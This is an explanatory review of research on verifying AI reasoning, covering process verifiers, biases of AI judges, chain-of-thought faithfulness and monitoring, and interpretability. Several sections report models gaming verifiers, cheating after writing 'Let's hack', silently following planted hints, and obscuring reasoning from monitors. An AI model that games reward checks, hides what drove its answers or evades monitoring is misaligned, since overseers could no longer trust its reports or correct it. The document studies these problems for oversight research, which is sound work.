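*PRO-Step* (2026) describes how other researchers reduced the labour of labelling steps. They had a model finish a solution many times from a given step, and labelled the step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. This partly gives up the advantage of a process check, since a false step that usually leads to the right answer will get a good label. Some later verifiers also write out their reasons before labelling a step, so a person can see what they flag as wrong.

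### Who checks the verifier

A proof has no final number to check against an answer key, so a verifier matters more for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. Mathematicians rated a sample of proofs, giving each a score *s* of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier read a proof, listed any faults and gave its own score *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| if it used the required format.

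This reward has the same weakness as rewarding a mathematics model for its answers, since the verifier could be right for the wrong reason. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets the full reward for scoring it 0, even if the fault it reports doesn't exist.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a third model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings, so some of the rise may have come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are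 better.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof and accurately explained why it failed would earn 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect would earn nothing.

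As the proofs became harder to judge, the team relied less on people. They ran the verifier several times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every fault it reported. If the votes upheld enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they upheld no faults, the proof counted as correct. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

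The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts assessed the proofs, so the score doesn't depend on the system's own assessment of them.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if eight separate runs of the verifier all accept it. If each run has a 30% chance of detecting a certain flaw, the chance that eight independent runs all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. But the rule also rejects more sound proofs. If each run wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, all eight will accept it only about 66% of the time. Extra runs also don't help with a flaw that the verifier never detects.

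The proof checker Lean can also supply the labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in English and in Lean, without telling it whether Lean accepted the code. They labelled the steps before the first failure as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotation.

Lean can also reject a mathematically sound step because of a coding problem, so a second model sorted the failures. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked its work by having Claude Opus 5 read some of the proofs without seeing the labels. Claude found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect. The team then dropped the kinds of failure that mostly came from the code. Even in the two largest categories they kept, Claude judged 26 of 60 supposedly faulty steps to be sound.

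Despite these doubtful labels, a small verifier trained on them did better on four of five tests than one trained on Lightman's human labels. On 200 proofs held back from training, it labelled every step correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the other verifier. Four leading commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%, and all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. The models may share a weakness, but some of the labels on those proofs may also be wrong, so that correct answers were marked as errors.

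A trained verifier is itself a neural network and can learn shortcuts, such as calling every step correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues blocked that shortcut by multiplying the share of sound steps that the verifier accepted by the share of faulty steps that it caught, so approving every step of a flawed proof scores zero on that part of the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of a subtler problem, that a model trained to score well with a verifier may exploit the verifier's flaws without reasoning any better. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, a learned verifier is also opaque, so relying on it means using one opaque system to judge another.

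### How often correct answers have flawed steps

The highest estimates come from small models. Advani analysed 10,734 written solutions by three models with seven or eight billion weights. The questions covered school mathematics, everyday science and facts from several documents. Three AI judges scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

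These figures are hard to interpret because a solution's average score depends on its length. With one completely wrong step, a four-step solution scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a ten-step solution scores 0.9 and passes. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step also scores 0.75, however trivial the fault. The true share of correct answers with unsound reasoning could therefore be higher or lower than Advani's figures.

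In GRACE, Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of solutions with at least one "unfaithful" step still ended in the right answer. They called a step "unfaithful" if the documents did not support it, whether or not it described what caused the answer. The figure looks similar to Advani's but is not directly comparable, because Advani measured the share of correct answers whose solutions were flawed.

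Suppose a model writes 900 solutions with sound reasoning and correct answers, and 100 that contain an unsupported step. If half of the flawed solutions reach the correct answer, the GRACE figure would be 50%, but only about 5% of the model's 950 correct answers would come from flawed reasoning.

Pham and colleagues labelled the steps more carefully. Four annotators worked in two pairs. Both members of a pair read each of its solutions independently, and a fifth annotator settled their disagreements. But to make the test hard, the researchers chose 437 solutions on which AI judges had disagreed, so the results don't show how common unsupported steps are in ordinary use. Unsupported steps made up 43.7% of the steps from models with seven to 14 billion weights, compared with 23.8% from models with 27 to 35 billion.

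The best evidence on frontier models shows an even lower rate of correct answers with false steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 very hard physics questions. Of the models' 154 correct answers, 24 (about 16%) had at least one false step. The lower figure is encouraging because these questions were far harder than Advani's and a single false claim was enough to count. It is also uncertain, because physicists and AI reviewers often disagreed about the errors, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

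A solution can contain a false step and still reach the correct answer by sound reasoning. The model may correct the mistake later, or the false claim may be about an idea it then abandons. Yeadon and colleagues counted the first false claim whether or not the answer depended on it.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery as reaching a correct answer in a solution that contains a flaw. On one set of mathematics problems, small models trained to reason at length recovered in 40.8% of their flawed solutions, compared with 17.8% for models without that training. The models trained to reason at length also corrected themselves much more often. But the flaws include lucky guesses, which are correct by definition, so the recovery rate covers both mistakes that a model repaired and those that happened not to affect the answer.

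Process checks can also miss an unintelligent solution in which every step is true. Ren and colleagues point out that a model may guess an answer and then correctly verify that it meets the problem's conditions, so a search for false steps may find nothing wrong. They told models to avoid guesses and other substitutes for a derivation, and to give no answer if they had no derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the share of correct answers fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share that was both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

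### AI judges

The models that graded Sun and colleagues' spoiled solutions often missed bad reasoning behind a right answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested how much the answer itself influences such judges by asking eight models to find errors in the physics solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Each judge's score was the average of the share of flawed solutions it caught and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing would give 50%. Knowing the answer raised the average score from 63.7% to 79.6%.

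Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the judges' detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. For flawed solutions with right answers, the rate fell by eight points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The judges were evidently comparing answers more than checking steps.

The team then kept the solutions unchanged but gave the judges false answers. When seven of the judges were told that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, they reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and did worse than when they had no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, reports of errors rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new reports, the judge said the error was in an intermediate step.

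A judge that finds a fault because it expects one is no use for recognising an unintelligent solution, which has a right answer but a bad method. Hiding the answer removes the bias, but the judges scored not far above guessing when the answer was hidden. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four smaller models in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* and found that supplying the correct answer did not significantly change how well they found errors in 11 of 12 comparisons. With or without the answer, these models identified the first faulty step only 58% to 67% of the time.

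Models have further difficulty judging their own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without admitting the error. They then showed each model its own response and asked whether it combined a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. On average, the models said yes about 79% of the time, a score of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 1.00, while the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05.

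When the explanation was supposed to be incomplete instead of wrong, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing. So either models find missing steps harder to recognise than false ones, or they find it harder to leave steps out on purpose than to write false ones. The result doesn't show which, because nobody checked independently that the explanations had the intended fault. If GPT-5 wrote a sound explanation by mistake and later called it sound, it lost a mark even though its judgment was correct.

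GPT-4o's perfect score is also doubtful because the expected reply was always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would get 1.00 too. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from real consistency. They also found that the more self-consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had identified in a separate collection, so a model that approves its own work may be repeating a mistake.

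Earlier studies found that AI judges favour their own writing. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported the same bias in recent models, which preferred their own output to better human work. When Advani told the small models to criticise their reasoning or verify each step, the quality of their steps fell in 78% of the conditions tested. He suspects that they produced text that resembled criticism and invented new errors, but he does not assume that larger models would do the same.

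### Human judges

People also accept bad reasoning when it looks complete and ends in the right answer, as some of the adults who graded Sun and colleagues' spoiled solutions did. But that experiment doesn't separate the effect of fluent writing from the effects of a correct answer or a reader's weak mathematics.

Even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues trained six annotators on worked examples and had them independently mark 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one.

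The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. Some readers see this as a mistake and others as a sensible experiment. Yeadon and colleagues eventually decided to accept unsuccessful approaches but not false claims made along the way. A judge applying this rule still needs to know enough physics to recognise a false claim.

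## Whether written reasoning reports the method the model used

A judge who knows enough physics can check every line of a solution and still not know how the model reached its answer. The pupil who crossed out the sixes in 16/64 could write underneath that he had divided the top and bottom by 16. That working is correct and would pass any process check, but he would still get 12/24 wrong by crossing out the twos. A process check therefore exposes a hidden bad method only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what caused the answer.

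### When a calculation has to pass through the text

The best reason to expect faithful reasoning is the way language models are built. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each fragment of text in a single pass through their layers. The calculation can draw on earlier fragments, but a result from a high layer can return to a low one only if the model writes it down, which makes it part of the next input.

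Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem needs 200 steps in strict order, the calculation must pass through the model's written reasoning at least three times. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough problems this text serves as the model's working memory. They also expect that people can read it, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

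If engineers reward only final answers, they don't directly push a model to make its reasoning look respectable. Some models have written "Let's hack" before cheating, and one wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Reading the reasoning can also help developers notice that memorisation has distorted a test. Process rewards, which score the reasoning steps, could make the reasoning less informative, because a model that learns to write steps a judge likes may describe its decisions less faithfully.

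Developers usually have a monitor, an automated system, check the written reasoning for signs of trouble. In 2025, Guan and colleagues built a widely used set of tests for such monitors. In one test, the monitor has to tell whether a model applied a certain theorem while solving a mathematics problem, which is close to identifying the model's method. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

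The argument from working memory shows only that some of the reasoning on a hard problem is in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that the rest could stay hidden, and that a model might use words with meanings of its own. The argument is weakest for unintelligent solutions. Recalling a memorised answer or detecting a pink tint takes so few steps that a model can do it in a single pass, and the reasoning it then writes need not reflect what it did.

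### Four conditions for a faithful account

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions. In its example, a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model squares both sides and adds the squares to get 169, takes the square root to get 13 cm for the third side, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

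Causal relevance means that each written step affects the answer. A step is irrelevant if you could replace it with its opposite and the model would still give the same answer. For example, a model finding a triangle's perimeter might write that the third side is 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and correctly conclude that the perimeter is 30. It has corrected the error without mentioning it, so some of the calculation took place outside the written steps.

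Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the reasoning. Suppose someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. A model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32. The earlier steps are still correct, but they no longer determine the answer.

Completeness means that the text includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though Barez and colleagues don't require it to record every internal operation. A model that copied the false hint would have to mention the hint. A model that simply remembered the perimeter of a 5-12-13 triangle would have to say so, even if it also wrote out a correct calculation.

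Soundness means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic. A model might find the longest side by adding the other two and subtracting 4. This gives the correct answer, 13, here, but for sides of 3 and 4 it gives 3 instead of 5. If the model wrote down this rule, its account would meet the other three conditions but not soundness.

Barez and colleagues call the conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The second statement is more useful here, because an accurate description of a bad rule is what a judge needs to recognise an unintelligent solution. Soundness is therefore better understood as a property of the method than of the report.

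Many researchers assume that a chain of thought accurately describes what happened inside the model. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that discuss chains of thought. In 217 of them, part of the method or the safety argument relied on this assumption. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

### Planted hints

Researchers can rarely see what caused an answer, so they often supply a cause themselves, as Pfungst did when he deliberately held still and the horse Hans went on tapping. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and keep the cases where the hint changed the answer. Then they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

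In an early experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always in the same place. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that place even when it was wrong, and never gave its position as a reason. Instead, the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Others were presented as coming from unauthorised access to the system. On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity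 doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. Its rate of mentioning them rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

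One question asked which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish. A judge who knew some medicine could reject that argument, because the hinted answer was wrong. If the hint had been correct, the model could have written a good argument for it, and a reader could not have told from the text that the model had copied the answer.

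These models are nearly two years old, and Anthropic pointed out that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tested whether harder hints make a difference, but only on Gemini models. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Arav Dhoot extended their work to 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. He gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer and added a hint pointing to a wrong option.

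All 11 models chose an option more often when a simple hint pointed to it, even counting only the answers that didn't mention the hint. The increase was three percentage points for the models most open about using hints and 38 for GPT-5.5, so newer models still have this problem.

The complex hints required a calculation. One gave the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. The models hardly ever followed such hints silently, with a largest excess of five points over the rate without a hint. Models that used the hint wrote out the calculation. Dhoot warns that some may have ignored the hint because they couldn't decode it or were less inclined to use it, in which case their results wouldn't show whether they are open about using hints.

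He also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode various hints. Most needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't. Even when models could have decoded a hint silently, they left it out of their written reasoning less than 30% of the time. So models often write down more than they have to, though Dhoot notes that this could change if developers trained models against monitors.

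### Swapped traces, dots and removed steps

Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer. Other experiments change the reasoning to see whether this affects the answer. In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces (its written steps) with incorrect or irrelevant ones. Quanta Magazine reports that this did not make the model worse at a formal reasoning task. Even when the group trained the model only on correct traces, the model sometimes wrote an invalid trace but a correct solution.

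Kambhampati compares a model's written reasoning to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. He thinks a model retrieves something close to the examples it learned from, and that the text makes a useful retrieval more likely. On this view, a judge who reads the steps as a description of the model's method misunderstands their purpose.

Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes work as well as readable reasoning, which shows that a model can do useful work while writing text that describes none of it. Each dot gives the model another pass through its layers and so more room to calculate. But identical dots can't carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next, so they can't replace working memory on a problem with many steps in strict order. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Korbak and colleagues,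 though the two seem to conflict.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model there, and asked for its final result. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is

½(|*N*| + |*S*|),

where *N* is the change in the model's confidence in its original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and *S* is the change when they are not. The researchers need both because a step may seem unnecessary only when the same information appears elsewhere.

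In the triangle example, suppose the model checks its work by writing 13² = 169. If changing this line lowers its confidence in the answer 30 from 99.0% to 98.6%, then *N* is 0.004. If the earlier steps are wrong and the change lowers its confidence from 31.0% to 30.8%, then *S* is 0.002. The score is 0.003, below the researchers' threshold of 0.005, so they would call the step decorative.

On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. All three are recent models with public weights. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were steps where a model appeared to check its own work.

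A decorative step may be a correct calculation that the model didn't need because it could nearly solve the problem in one pass. Zhao, Sun and colleagues also found that removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring half barely affected it. The text therefore contains some steps the model depends on, but a reader can't tell which, because they are mixed with decorative steps that look the same.

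### Omissions and false reports

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiments count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network performs so many operations that any readable description must leave most of them out. Written reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other things that influenced the answer.

They gave hints to three small models and, as usual, at least 80% of the texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the texts that had failed. In one, they replaced the text with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the texts passed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget what one step said, and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without written reasoning. For one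 model, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed this answer when forgotten.

They also generated many texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one text in a group of *k* mentions the hint. If *c* of *n* texts mention it, that chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With hints from a professor, one model got close to 90% for groups of 16, and the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata, larger groups made little difference.

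Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that models often omit the hint to save space, not because their account is false. But a model that mentions a hint only 13% of the time would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a judge who read one of its texts would usually miss the hint. Their point about terminology is fair, since a text can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. But an omission can be as bad as a falsehood for recognising a shortcut if what is missing is the cue.

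*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains how such a text could arise. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which consideration to mention next, and a hint can bias each one slightly. Every sentence then helps produce the answer and none is obviously wrong, but the argument still reaches the answer the hint suggested. The post argues that this could produce some harmful behaviour but not complicated schemes, which need explicit planning.

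METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) also argues that complete faithfulness is too high a standard. It treats the written reasoning as a tool the model uses to remember and plan, and its experiments suggest that this text might contain enough for developers to monitor the model in practice. This result is more encouraging for detecting an elaborate plan than for detecting a cue that the model can use in a single pass.

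### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A judge may not understand a faithful text well enough to use it, and may still learn something from an unfaithful one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often present evidence of faithfulness as evidence of monitorability, or the reverse.

In one of their studies, a model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found some evidence that its written analysis reflected what was happening inside it. They asked a panel of three AI judges to assess that analysis, and gave them the code, the model's answer and the correct answer. The judges got every part right in 42% of cases, whereas always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 53%.

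One of the analyses claimed that zero bytes embedded in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong, because every function involved stops at the same zero byte. Two human reviewers rejected the claim, but all three judges accepted it. The judges had the information they needed to catch the error, so their mistake is not evidence about whether the analysis was faithful.

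In the other study, a monitor correctly identified which of a model's answers a hint had changed. But a rule based only on the final answers did just as well, so the written reasoning may have contributed nothing, and the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists similar points of failure. The text may omit the relevant information or express it in a way nobody can follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. A better monitor can't help when the information is missing. The paper reports that training can make a model's text more informative, but leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

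### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody can look up a model's real method, so researchers mostly measure faithfulness by its consequences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help you predict what the model will do next. Suppose you have seen the pupil turn 16/64 into 1/4 and must predict his answer for 12/24. You will correctly predict 1/4 if he tells you that he crosses out shared digits, but wrongly predict 1/2 if he tells you that he divided the top and bottom by 16.

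They call their measure normalised simulatability gain. Another AI model, the predictor, sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. If *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the gain is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

If explanations raise the share from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the gain is 1/3. A perfect explanation would score 1, a useless one 0, and a misleading one less than 0.

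Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs described two people who differed in at most two respects, such as two patients of different ages. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour. But in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

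In one such case, a driverless car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Its first explanation was reasonable, and only its answer to the second question showed that the model wasn't consistently following the principle it had cited.

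The gain can also be low because a model's answers are inconsistent, even if its explanations are not misleading. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no explanation can raise a predictor's accuracy on that question above 60%. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write shorter reasoning, and found that less consistent answers were usually the main reason the gain fell. One model had used blood glucose as its main criterion for diabetes. After the training, its texts still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed it, and its gain on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

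They also found that when the change between two questions altered the model's answer, reading the reasoning made predictions two to three percentage points worse. A perfect predictor would have improved by six to ten points. The overall gain therefore came from cases in which the answer stayed the same. The loss matters more for detecting shortcuts, because a judge looking for a cue needs to know what would change the answer. The models tested had four to eight billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

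Other measures test whether a monitor detects a planted influence, such as a hint. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tests without a hint and 80 of 100 with it. At least 30 of the 80 passes are then due to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of passes that the monitor attributes to the hint by this minimum share, and caps the score at 1. A monitor that flagged 15 of the 80 passes would score 0.5, but one that flagged all 80 would score 1, even if some of those flags were false alarms. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a measure from Guan and colleagues that also counts how often the monitor correctly reports no influence. By that measure, their shortened texts were mostly as easy to monitor as the originals, even where the simulatability gain had fallen.

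These measures can disagree because each is only a proxy. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that there is no standard measure when the model's real reasoning is unknown, and that people may not be able to judge it either. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore studies only how much the proxies agree, without claiming any of them is valid.

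To test a measure of faithfulness, researchers need texts whose faithfulness they already know. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models' stored knowledge to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. The measures distinguished the two more reliably on some tasks and models than on others. The measure that replaces the text with filler did best overall. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several measures on two models, one of which was known to mention hints more often. A measure based on how much a model's answers shift when the text is removed wrongly ranked that model as the less faithful of the two.

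Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built a larger collection of known cases, BonaFide, in 2026. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses 1,016 of its texts, all from cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Because 87.5% of these texts are unfaithful, a measure that called every text unfaithful would be right that often. The labels are more reliable than an expert's opinion because the researchers planted the cause of the wrong answer, but they cover only causes that researchers think to test.

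### What models can report about themselves

A model might be able to describe its own method even if it doesn't do so unprompted. Mayne and colleagues compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

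That is good evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model, but the model could produce them without observing its own workings. The same weights produce both the decision and the explanation, so a model that gives too much importance to glucose will probably base its decision on glucose and also write about glucose, even if the explanation isn't a report of how it decided.

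Researchers who examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on something like a table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues note that this description left out the table. The model described the method taught in schools, which it could have learned to describe from any arithmetic textbook.

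Deliberate concealment does not seem to explain most misleading reports. When Mayne and colleagues asked models to predict people's incomes, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 40% more likely, and changing their occupation made one about 25% more likely. Changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. If the models had been hiding socially awkward reasons, sex, race and age would probably have had the larger effect. The models seem to have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

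### Newer models and published summaries

The argument from working memory depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, and that is changing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what developers had disclosed up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its written reasoning was still legible and informative.

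Journalists reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can send its numbers through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, the model would no longer have to write down intermediate results three times during a 200-step calculation, and a judge would learn less from the text about hard problems as well as easy ones.

GPT-6 Astra is also much better than its predecessors at reshaping or obscuring its reasoning when told to. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon. Davies and Bearman point out that a model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so. The evidence on faithfulness itself is mixed. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models, while OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful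 than an earlier model in some situations.

Outsiders can't tell what method a model used from the edited reasoning that companies publish. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it, but the published text was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

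A summary of a model's reasoning can describe the mathematics accurately and still omit the evidence a judge needs. Li and colleagues warn that summarising may delete hesitations, abandoned attempts and corrections, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If a model had guessed the answer and then looked for a justification, the summary might well leave out the guess.

Developers may withhold a model's raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving access to qualified outsiders instead of the public, as several companies did when they shared raw reasoning with METR for a pilot assessment. Publishing all of the reasoning might also make it less faithful, because companies would be under pressure to train models to write reasoning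 that looks safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore made no recommendation for or against publishing it.

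## Looking inside the network for the method

Interpretability researchers study the network itself because a model's raw reasoning, even if published, may never mention a bad method the model used. Two methods can produce the same answer and the same written working, but the calculations between question and answer must differ somewhere. Those calculations happen on a computer, so researchers can record every number, change one and run the question again, which Pfungst could not do with the horse Hans.

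Some people conclude that we can distinguish a good method from a bad one only by examining the model's internal calculation. Barez and colleagues, for example, list hidden shortcuts as detectable only from inside the network. In these cases, a model uses something like a memorised pattern but writes a coherent solution that leaves it out, so nothing in the text looks wrong.

This is too strong as a general claim. Unless two methods agree on every possible question, some question will get different answers from them, and Pfungst found one without looking inside the horse. But he had to guess which cue to remove. The better argument for looking inside the network is that it can reveal a cue nobody has thought of.

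### Relevance heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps of the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier, using a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score the network gave to an answer, such as "horse", and shares that score out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

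*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*zᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *zₖⱼ*) *Rⱼ*.

Here *Rⱼ* is the relevance of unit *j*, and *zᵢⱼ* is the amount that unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8, and the two units that fed it contributed 3 and 1. Those two units receive relevances of 6 and 2. Every unit passes on all its relevance, so the pixels' scores add up to the score for "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the usual test. In pictures of horses, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older program's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The tags had gone unnoticed because few people look through a collection of that size.

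The team confirmed the finding by changing the pictures. Cutting off the tag greatly reduced the older program's confidence in the answer "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older program's answer from "car" to "horse".

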